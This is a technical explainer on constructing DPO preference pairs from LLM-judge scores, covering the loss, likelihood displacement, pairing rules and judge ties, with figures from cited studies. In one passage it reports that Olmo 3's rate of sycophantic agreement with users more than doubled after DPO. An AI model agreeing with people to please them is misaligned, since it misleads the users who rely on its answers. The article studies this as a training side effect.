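# Building preference pairs for direct preference optimisation from judge scores when answers tie, are partly correct or are all wrong

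## What does a preference pair teach a model, and where do judge scores come in?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, a winner and a loser, and training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and does not sample responses during training. It needs many pairs, though, and someone or something has to decide which response in each pair is better.

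In the original recipe, human labellers decided, but now another model usually does. A developer samples several responses to a prompt, called candidates, most often from the model being trained (which makes them "on-policy"). A judge, which is either a language model or a trained reward model, then scores or compares them. If answers can be checked, a verifier can label the candidates instead, for example by matching the final answer against a known one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, did this for coding problems, with winners that had passed execution checks and losers that had each failed at least one unit test. The developer then picks winners and losers from the labelled candidates and uses them for DPO training.

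*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) documents a complete pipeline of this kind for a family of Japanese and English models. The LLM-jp team sampled four candidates per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score each for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10. They paired the highest scorer, as the winner, with the lowest, as the loser, and broke ties with a fixed-seed random draw. They kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the two scores were at least 2 apart, and neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, including pairs from safety prompts, which had slightly different thresholds. Other teams rank candidates on more than the judge's scores. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), for example, also factors in response length and the language of the model's reasoning when ranking four candidates,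 and 60,850 rows of prompts yielded 12,204 pairs for the smaller of its two models.

### The loss, and what one pair does

Here, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The reference policy is a frozen model that DPO measures change against, normally a copy of the model from before DPO began.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual reinforcement learning goal: earn a high reward r, and pay a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the reference policy. The best policy for that goal has a known form, with π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So a language model carries an implicit reward for every response, namely β times the response's gain in log-probability over the reference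 policy. The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which response w beats response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, and maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

m = β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

loss = −log σ(m)

Here m is the implicit reward margin: the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The gradient of the loss is

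−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

Training steps against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and about 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

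These formulas contain no judge scores. A pair that the judge scored 8 against 3 enters the loss in the same way as a pair it scored 8 against 7, because the loss uses only which answer won, not the score gap (the winner's score minus the loser's). In the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger preference means winning more often. A reward difference of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. If many people vote on the same pair, the split of their votes records the strength of the preference. If the answer with the higher judge score always wins, the pair gets only a single vote. Since −log σ(m) keeps falling however large m grows, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing m, on close calls as well as clear ones. Some variants restore some of this information. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes ODPO, which adds an offset to allow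 for preference gaps of different sizes. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built losses with a tie outcome, which plain DPO lacks.

The weights also start out independent of the judge's scores. If the reference policy is the starting model, then π and π_ref agree at the first update, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight one half. The weights differ only as training goes on. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the weights of 1,000 pairs over the course of training for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of pairs by weight held 11 to 12% of the total, close to the 10% of an even split. After three passes, the top tenth held 44 to 52%. The weight gathers on pairs that are hard to fit, because their margins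 stay small. The judge's confidence doesn't directly affect the weights.

Pairs with equal weights can still have different effects, because the bracket differs from pair to pair. When two responses start with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, leaving the gradients for the places where the responses differ. Sasaki and Sato found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient difference were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20% for ordinary fine-tuning on the winner alone. The model therefore learns mainly from the differences between the two responses.

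*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy with the lowest loss over a whole dataset gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × (y's frequency among winners / y's frequency among losers)^(1/β). The derivation assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently. A response that appears equally often among winners and losers has a ratio of one, so the data neither favour nor penalise it.

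### Why the margin can grow while both probabilities fall

The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, so very different outcomes can give the same loss. Take β = 0.5, and suppose the winner starts with a log-probability of −40 and the loser with −42. If training moves them to −38 and −46, the margin is 0.5 · (2 + 4) = 3, and the winner is about seven times as probable as before. If training moves them to −43 and −51, the margin is 0.5 · (−3 + 9) = 3, so the loss is the same, but the winner is only about one-twentieth as probable as before and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

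Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the second outcome likelihood displacement, where the winners' log-probability falls along with the loss. This can happen despite the reference policy, which is there to penalise drift, because the loss compares the model with that policy only on the responses in the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a goal whose penalty ignores every response outside the dataset. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best policies for that goal give every response in the data at most 1/e, about 37%, of its original probability.

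The two gradients in the bracket, g_w and g_l, determine whether training on a pair lowers the winner's log-probability. A small training step on this pair alone changes the margin in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. It changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, which can be negative. When the responses have little in common, g_w·g_l is near zero and the winner's log-probability rises. When they are alike, the gradients overlap, so lowering the loser's log-probability also pulls down the winner's. If g_l is enough larger than g_w, the winner's log-probability falls overall. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

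When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. For longer responses, they used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two responses in a pair were, and tested the score on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The more similar the two responses were, the further the preferred response's log-probability fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict the fall.

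Their safety experiment resembles the problem of tied candidates. They sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge marked each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break the tie when both responses were of the same kind. Both were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most training pairs preferred one refusal to another. After training, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the drop came mainly from pairing two responses of the same kind rather than from which one was preferred. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses avoided the drop.

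Displacement is harmless when probability moves from one good answer to another phrasing of it, which Razin and colleagues suspect is common in general instruction-following. But it can persist throughout training. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the winners whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. Over the same period, the model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 51.8% to 34.7%. With a modified loss that damped the fall in winners' probability, the win rate stayed near 51%, which is some evidence that displacement caused part of the decline, rather than the extra epochs alone. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a likelihood term for winners also largely suppresses the fall in their probability.

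### Three ways of judging, and two kinds of reference

Everything a model learns about quality from DPO thus comes from the choice of winner and loser, and the form of the judging limits that choice. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate alone; *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for instance, uses a single integer from 0 to 100. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two candidates and says which is better, though the same paper also allows a tie, so the possible answers are A, B or TIE. In listwise judging, the judge sees all the candidates at once and picks the best or ranks them, as in the best-of-four test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

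To help decide which of two candidate answers is better, a judge can also compare them with a reference answer, a fixed response to the prompt such as a known solution or a stronger model's attempt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave small judges an answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside the two candidates. The reference answer is separate from the reference policy, which is a model that the DPO loss later uses to measure how far training has moved the probabilities.

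### Six candidates for one question

Suppose a model produces six candidate answers to one arithmetic question. A verifier has the correct answer, but the judge scores each candidate pointwise out of 10 without access to that answer.

| Candidate | Verifier | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 8 |
| B | correct | 8 |
| C | correct | 6 |
| D | incorrect | 8 |
| E | incorrect | 5 |
| F | incorrect | 3 |

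This is a mixed prompt, meaning that at least one candidate is correct and at least one is incorrect. The judge's scores are decent but flawed. It gave low scores to the poor attempts E and F, but it gave only a middling score to C, which is correct, and a high score to D, which is wrong but presumably fluent.

Six candidates make 15 pairs. Three pairs are tied (A with B, A with D, B with D), and the other 12 have different scores. In six of those 12, a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. In two, both answers are correct, and in three, both are incorrect. In the last, D, which is incorrect, scores higher than C, which is correct.

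The rule from LLM-jp-4 pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and chooses at random among ties. Here the loser is F and the winner is A, B or D with equal probability, so one time in three DPO receives D, a wrong answer, as the winner. The team's score thresholds would accept D over F, just as they would A over F, since 8 is above 6 and the gap is 5. Using every untied pair doesn't help either, because D then wins three times and never loses, the same as A and B.

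## When the scores differ, which two responses should be paired?

Suppose a judge gives each of sixteen candidates for a prompt a different score, and there is no verifier. The developer then has to choose which of the 120 possible pairs to train on. The most common rule, best against worst, makes the highest-scoring candidate the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Two variants keep that winner but replace the loser with either a random other candidate or a moderately poor one. A minimum score gap instead admits any pair whose scores differ by more than a set amount, so one prompt can supply many pairs or none. Some teams, such as LLM-jp-4's, use the minimum gap only to drop best-against-worst pairs whose scores are too close.

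*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and scored them with a reward model. They set the minimum gap between paired responses as a Bradley–Terry win probability, σ(r(w) − r(l)), so a threshold of 0.85 requires a reward difference of about 1.7. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with an older model's.

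| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | none | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| All pairs above 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| All pairs above 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| All pairs above 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are between 2 and 3 points, so that column shows that DPO helped but gives little evidence about which rule is best. On MT-Bench, choosing the loser at random left the model slightly worse than no DPO, and the same happened on a second set of prompts. Khaki and colleagues attribute this to cases where the randomly chosen loser was itself a good response. The gap rule did best, and it kept its lead on MT-Bench when they cut its data to the same number of pairs as the other rules.

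It's hard to know where to set the threshold, though. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval result by 5.5 points on these prompts but lowered it by 7.4 points on the second set. The same threshold is also stricter with some judges than with others. On the second set, a threshold of 0.85 kept 33,755 pairs with one reward model and 11,458 with a weaker one, whose scores were closer to the mean.

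### Best against worst with hundreds of samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses helps best-against-worst pairing only up to a point, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned the base versions on chat data first. They sampled up to 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's over 805 questions, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

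Pairing the best response with the worst gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate that rose from 31.9% with two samples to 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The win rates of both Mistral models also eventually fell, and that of the Llama base model fluctuated without a clear gain.

To look for a better rule, Xiao and colleagues treated the 200 scores for each prompt as roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on each, for a total of 84 runs.

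In most cases the best pairing had its winner at μ + 2σ and its loser at μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% this way, about 3 points higher than when the best of five responses was paired with the worst. With the same winner and a loser at μ + σ, it reached only 34.63%, still well above the 23.75% it scored before DPO. None of the 84 runs lowered a model's score.

They also repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

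| Loser | Winner: best of 400 | Winner: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | n/a |

Xiao and colleagues call a loser at μ − 2σ crucial, but in this table an average loser did almost as well when the winner was the best of 400 responses (48.21% against 49.09%). The advantage of μ − 2σ is clearer when the winner is at μ + 2σ, where it beats an average loser by about 4 points. Performance drops most when the loser is the very worst response or is close to the winner.

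The lowest-scoring response is a surprisingly poor choice of loser. Replacing it with the response nearest μ − 2σ, while keeping the same winner, raised the win rate from 43.11% to 48.12%. Among 200 roughly normal scores, only four or five fall below μ − 2σ, so this response is about the fifth-worst. Losers at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ did about as badly as the lowest-scoring response, but in a sample of 200, the response closest to those points is usually the lowest-scoring one.

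Xiao and colleagues think the model overfits to outliers. Of the six datasets whose training loss they tracked, the one pairing the best response with the worst had the lowest loss but did not produce the best model. They also argue theoretically that the distance between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), which saturates the loss. But this puts the reward model's scores inside the loss, where DPO has the implicit reward margin, so the argument doesn't hold as it stands. A low training loss does imply that the margins have grown, which leaves the pairs with little weight. My best guess is that the worst of several hundred responses is often broken in an obvious way, so the model quickly learns to avoid it and then learns little more from the pair. Judges' mistakes may also be concentrated among the highest and lowest scores.

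Estimating μ − 2σ takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues propose a rule that works with fewer. The loser is the worst of five random samples, and the winner is the best of all n. As n grows, the winner improves while the loser stays about as bad. Results for all four models rose between n = 5 and n = 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. With a second reward model, results rose and then levelled off. The worst of five is meant to approximate μ − 2σ, but with normal scores it lies on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. The rule works anyway, which is some evidence that the loser's exact position isn't critical.

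The gain is modest for the amount of sampling. With 400 samples, their approach took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1%, about 4 points above their own run with five. In the earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO, the same model had already reached 48.2% with DPO on the best and worst of five responses. A developer who can sample only five candidates per prompt probably loses little by pairing the best with the worst.

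### Does the winner matter more than the loser?

Pan and colleagues argue that the winner's quality matters most and that the loser's often matters little. Part of their argument uses a formula for the lowest-loss policy, which depends on the data only through each response's ratio of wins to losses. If two datasets have the same winners and their losers differ only among responses that rarely win, this ratio is nearly the same in both for responses that are common among the winners. Both datasets therefore train the model towards similar policies.

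They also analyse a case in which the winners are fixed and the losers are fresh samples from the model in training. If β is small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the losers' average contribution to the gradient is proportional to the average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples. That average is Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Training then approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% and fine-tuning on the winners alone reached 35.8%.

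The main tests trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model with no prior preference training, on pairs drawn from five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model was used to grade the responses as best, high, medium, low or worst. With the best response as the winner, the trained model's win rate was 36.5% when the loser was the worst response and 33.6% when it was the "high" one. With the worst response as the loser, the win rate was 36.5% when the winner was the best response and 25.8% when it was the "low" one. The two losers in the first comparison differed by 5.3 points in average reward, and the two winners in the second by 4.0, so a one-point change in the winner's reward changed the win rate about five times as much as a one-point change in the loser's.

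A further test separated the effect of the winner's quality from that of the score gap. Pairing the same winners with worse losers raised the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 but added only 0.8 points to the win rate. Using better winners with about the same gap added 7 to 9 points.

This asymmetry appears mostly on AlpacaEval, though. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing the loser and changing the winner each moved the UltraFeedback results by 1.8 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, changing the loser moved them by 1.4 points and changing the winner by 1.6.

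Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both want a high-scoring winner, find that a broad range of losers work about equally well, and expect little from pairs whose responses are nearly alike. Pan and colleagues' top pairing on AlpacaEval was the best response against the worst of five, and Xiao and colleagues recommend the same loser. Their apparent conflict over pairing best with worst comes from sample size, since the harm appeared only with much larger samples.

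Findings still conflict on how much a badly chosen loser can hurt performance. In the 400-sample table, changing only the loser moves the result between 28% and 49%. Pan and colleagues saw a range of 3 points, but they did not test losers as extreme as the worst of 400 or losers very close to the winner. They also cite Khaki and colleagues as having found similar results for best against worst and best against random, which is a fair description of the AlpacaEval results but not of the MT-Bench results.

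### Evidence that the gap can matter more

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, challenge the idea that the winner's quality limits how far DPO can improve a model. In a toy experiment, they measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading winners and two-heading losers raised it to 81.1, although every winner had fewer headings than the model's initial average. When winners and losers both had three headings, the count barely changed, at 6.1. DPO can thus push a model well past its winners on the quality that distinguishes them from the losers.

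They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used, on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes. They tried all 21 combinations of sizes, always with the larger model's response as the winner. Average performance over 11 benchmarks rose with the quality gap between winners and losers up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better winners helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own responses, and added little after that. Pairing responses from the 3-billion-parameter model with those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data raised it to 63.0, although its winners were clearly better (4.44 against 3.98 out of 5).

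I don't think anyone has fully reconciled this with Pan and colleagues' results. The benchmarks explain only part of the disagreement, since the weak Qwen pairs also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2. Another possible reason is that Geng and colleagues took all winners from one model and all losers from another, which may make the difference between winners and losers more consistent than when a reward model sorts responses from many sources. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to pay attention to losers as well. The logarithm in the loss amplifies the loser's term as the loser's probability falls, so that term can come to dominate the updates.

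A quality gap between the two responses isn't always enough to improve the model. When Geng and colleagues paired the 72-billion-parameter model's responses with those of the 32- or 14-billion one, the trained model performed worse than it had before training. The probabilities of winners and losers both dropped during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when both responses are much better than what the model can write. On-policy candidates largely avoid the problem, because the model wrote them itself. The best of several such candidates will also usually be at least as good as the model's typical answer, and Geng and colleagues found that raising the winner's quality beyond that level makes little difference.

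The Allen Institute for AI applied this work in its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team included responses from weaker models in every set it judged, and used the worst response as the loser to widen the gap. For chat prompts, the team also limited the length difference within a pair to 100 tokens. Half of the data came from a judge, and most of the rest came from a fixed rule that preferred a 32-billion-parameter model's response to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

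Responses with a wide score gap can also differ in unwanted ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was higher after training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone than on the judged pairs alone. Using more than one pair of generators may make such unwanted differences less consistent. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), data from single generator pairs gave an average gain of 0.55% over seven benchmarks, and a mixture of many pairs gave 1.45%.

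### Which gaps are worth training on

A minimum score gap excludes pairs just below the threshold and keeps pairs just above it, even though their gaps are nearly the same. *Ada-RS* (2026) instead accepts each pair with a probability that rises with its gap.

The gap between the judge's scores also doesn't reflect what the model has already learned. If the model already strongly favours the winner, it will learn little from the pair, however far apart the scores are. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) tests a measure that compares the score gap with the model's current implicit reward margin. Keeping the top 40% of pairs by this measure, about 24,000, gave better models than keeping the top 40% by score gap alone. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead favours pairs with a small implicit reward margin,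 which also worked better than selecting by score gap. Besides the judge's scores, both methods need the model's probabilities for each response, which take fairly little extra compute to obtain.

### A composite score and a rule for who may win

*CantoneseLLM v2* gives the full formula for its composite ranking and the conditions a winner had to meet. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge, scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. The composite used three of these scores, rescaled from 0 to 1: overall quality (weight 3), completeness of the answer (3) and completeness of the reasoning (2). It also included a term for whether the reasoning was in Cantonese (2), and the logarithms of the answer's length (1.5) and the reasoning's length (0.8).

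The winner was the highest-scoring candidate that met the other criteria. The team barred any candidate that reasoned in another language, and any that skipped the reasoning and scored below 3 overall. The winner's final answer also had to be longer than the loser's, and their composite scores had to differ by at least 1.0. An extra point from the judge for overall quality adds only 0.75 to the composite, so it could not meet this threshold by itself. If the length term is a plain natural logarithm, doubling an answer's length adds 1.04, which is enough to meet it.

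These rules achieved the team's main goal, which was to get the smaller model to fill in its reasoning block. The model had often left the block empty, but after DPO it filled it in on all eight test prompts. Its benchmark average also rose from 49.0 to 59.2. However, the benchmark required single-letter answers, and the share of answers in that format fell from 70% to 10%. The team traced this to its own selection rules, which rewarded length twice and never rewarded following instructions. Because an eligibility rule applies to every pair in the dataset, even one that looks harmless can teach the model a strong habit.

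The same project tested whether a developer can skip the scoring and choose the winner by how each candidate was prompted. Two of the four candidates came from a system prompt that asked for extremely detailed answers, and the team had expected these to be better. The judge scored the plain ones higher, with averages of 3.25 against 2.79 for the smaller model and 3.78 against 3.53 for the larger. In direct comparisons for the smaller model, the plain candidate won on 54.2% of prompts, the verbose one won on 19.9%, and the rest were ties, so labelling the verbose candidates as winners would have contradicted the judge on more than half of the pairs.

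### A minimum gap applied to the six candidates

In the earlier example, a minimum score gap of 2 keeps 11 of the 12 untied pairs. It removes only C over E (6 against 5), which pairs a correct answer over an incorrect one. It keeps D over C (8 against 6), which teaches the model to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

Raising the threshold to 3 removes the pair that prefers D to C, but D is still preferred to E and F and is never the rejected response. At a threshold of 5, the only remaining pairs prefer A, B and D to F, and one of those three winners is wrong. Choosing a moderately poor response as the loser doesn't help here either. The mean score is 6.3 and the standard deviation is 1.9, so μ − 2σ is 2.5. The candidate closest to that is F, which would also be the loser if the best response were paired with the worst.

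No threshold can stop D from being preferred, because no candidate scores higher. D could lose to a correct answer only in its ties with A and B, and any minimum gap discards those pairs first.

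## Why do judges give so many equal scores, and can finer judgments separate them?

In the six-candidate example, A, B and D all scored 8, though A and B are correct and D is wrong. Answers may tie because they are equally good, as A and B may be, and then more judging won't find a better one. Or the judge may have rounded different assessments to the same number, in which case a finer judgment could separate them.

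Human ties seem to be mostly of the first kind. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Ties were most common between closely matched chatbots, with a median rate of 21.1%.

Separating the two kinds of tie requires an independent measure of quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) used a task that provides one, turning images of tables into HTML, where a program can compare each output with the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored outputs from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct table. It gave equal scores to 49.1% of pairs of different outputs on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Among pairs whose true quality differed by at least 0.05, it still tied 42.2% and 23.6%, so on the first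 dataset a real difference in quality made a tie only slightly less likely.

### About twenty scores for 5,000 prompts

The most detailed measurements are in Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The main dataset has 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each, all from Llama models. For each prompt, two responses came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. Each response has a label between 0 and 1, which Landesberg treats as its true quality. GPT-5 scored each response separately, from 0 to 100.

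GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, while the quality labels tied on only 16.1%. Scores spread evenly over 20 values would tie just 5% of the time, so the ties also reflect GPT-5's tendency to give responses to the same prompt the same score. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time. A rule that pairs the best response with the worst would then usually pick its winner at random from the tied responses, which is a problem if, as Pan and colleagues argue, the winner's quality matters more than the loser's.

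Landesberg measured "recovery", which is the gain from picking the top-scoring response instead of a random one, as a share of the gain from always picking the best. Recovery with GPT-5's scores was 21.0%. Picking by these scores selected the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from picking at random.

Yet the same scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels, which many teams would accept as evidence of a usable judge. Most of that correlation comes from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that detects this will produce scores that correlate with the labels, even if it gives all four responses to a prompt the same score. But a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them.

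Each GPT-5 score, like each label, is the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The two sets of deviations have a correlation of 0.27, so they contribute 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from prompt averages, which carry no information about which response should win.

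The choice of test responses can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the four similar responses apart.

Weak ranking and ties both contribute to the low recovery. If scores and quality within a prompt were normally distributed with correlation ρ and never tied, recovery would equal ρ, because a response that scores s standard deviations above average would have an expected quality ρs standard deviations above average. Recovery would then be 27% here, but it is actually 21%. Rounding also lowers ρ, so this comparison understates how much ties reduce recovery.

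Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Tied pairs | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Four of these judges tied at nearly the same rate, but their recovery ranged from 18.6% to 47.7%, so the tie rate alone is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that, on research-level mathematics, two gpt-oss models spread their scores across a 1-to-10 scale, while two Qwen models put most of theirs near 10. The LLM-jp-4 team used one of these gpt-oss models as its judge.

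These tests mix responses from different models or instructions, whereas DPO candidates usually come from a single model. Landesberg tested single-model candidates on only 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge gave equal scores to 69.4% of pairs, and recovery was 2.2%. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the result gives no reason to expect fewer ties among on-policy candidates.

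### Asking the judge to compare two answers

The simplest remedy is pairwise judging. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses that it had also scored pointwise, allowing a tie only if the two were indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Recovery, now measured for a choice between two responses, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates both figures.

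Of these pairs, 3,662 had tied pointwise despite having different quality labels. GPT-5 now picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar labels to 94.1% for pairs with very different ones. So GPT-5 could often tell which response was better even when it had given both the same score. A dataset built from these verdicts would still have about one reversed pair in five.

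The benefit may not carry over to choosing the best of four, which is closer to what pair construction needs. In one analysis, adding up wins from the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no prompt had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test, GPT-4.1-mini made all six on each of 100 prompts. Its recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% from four pointwise scores, and it used 2.4 times as many tokens. When GPT-5 did the same on 40 prompts, its recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with pointwise scores. These samples are small, and 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% on the main dataset that the two tests probably differ in more than sample size. Still, neither judge did better with comparisons, and Kim found that pairwise judging was no better than random choice at picking the best table.

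### Reading the score from the judge's probabilities

A written score doesn't show how close the judge came to writing a different one. Before writing the score, the judge assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it normally outputs the most probable one. The expected score is instead the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose two responses both get a written score of 8. For the first, the judge's probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. For the second, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The expected scores are

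first response: 0.1 · 7 + 0.6 · 8 + 0.3 · 9 = 8.2

second response: 0.3 · 7 + 0.6 · 8 + 0.1 · 9 = 7.8

The tie becomes a gap of 0.4. If the judge instead drew its scores at random from these probabilities, the first response would score higher 45% of the time, the second would score higher 13% of the time, and they would tie 42% of the time. Averaging many draws would bring the scores close to 8.2 and 7.8, but calculating them directly from the probabilities takes only one call per response.

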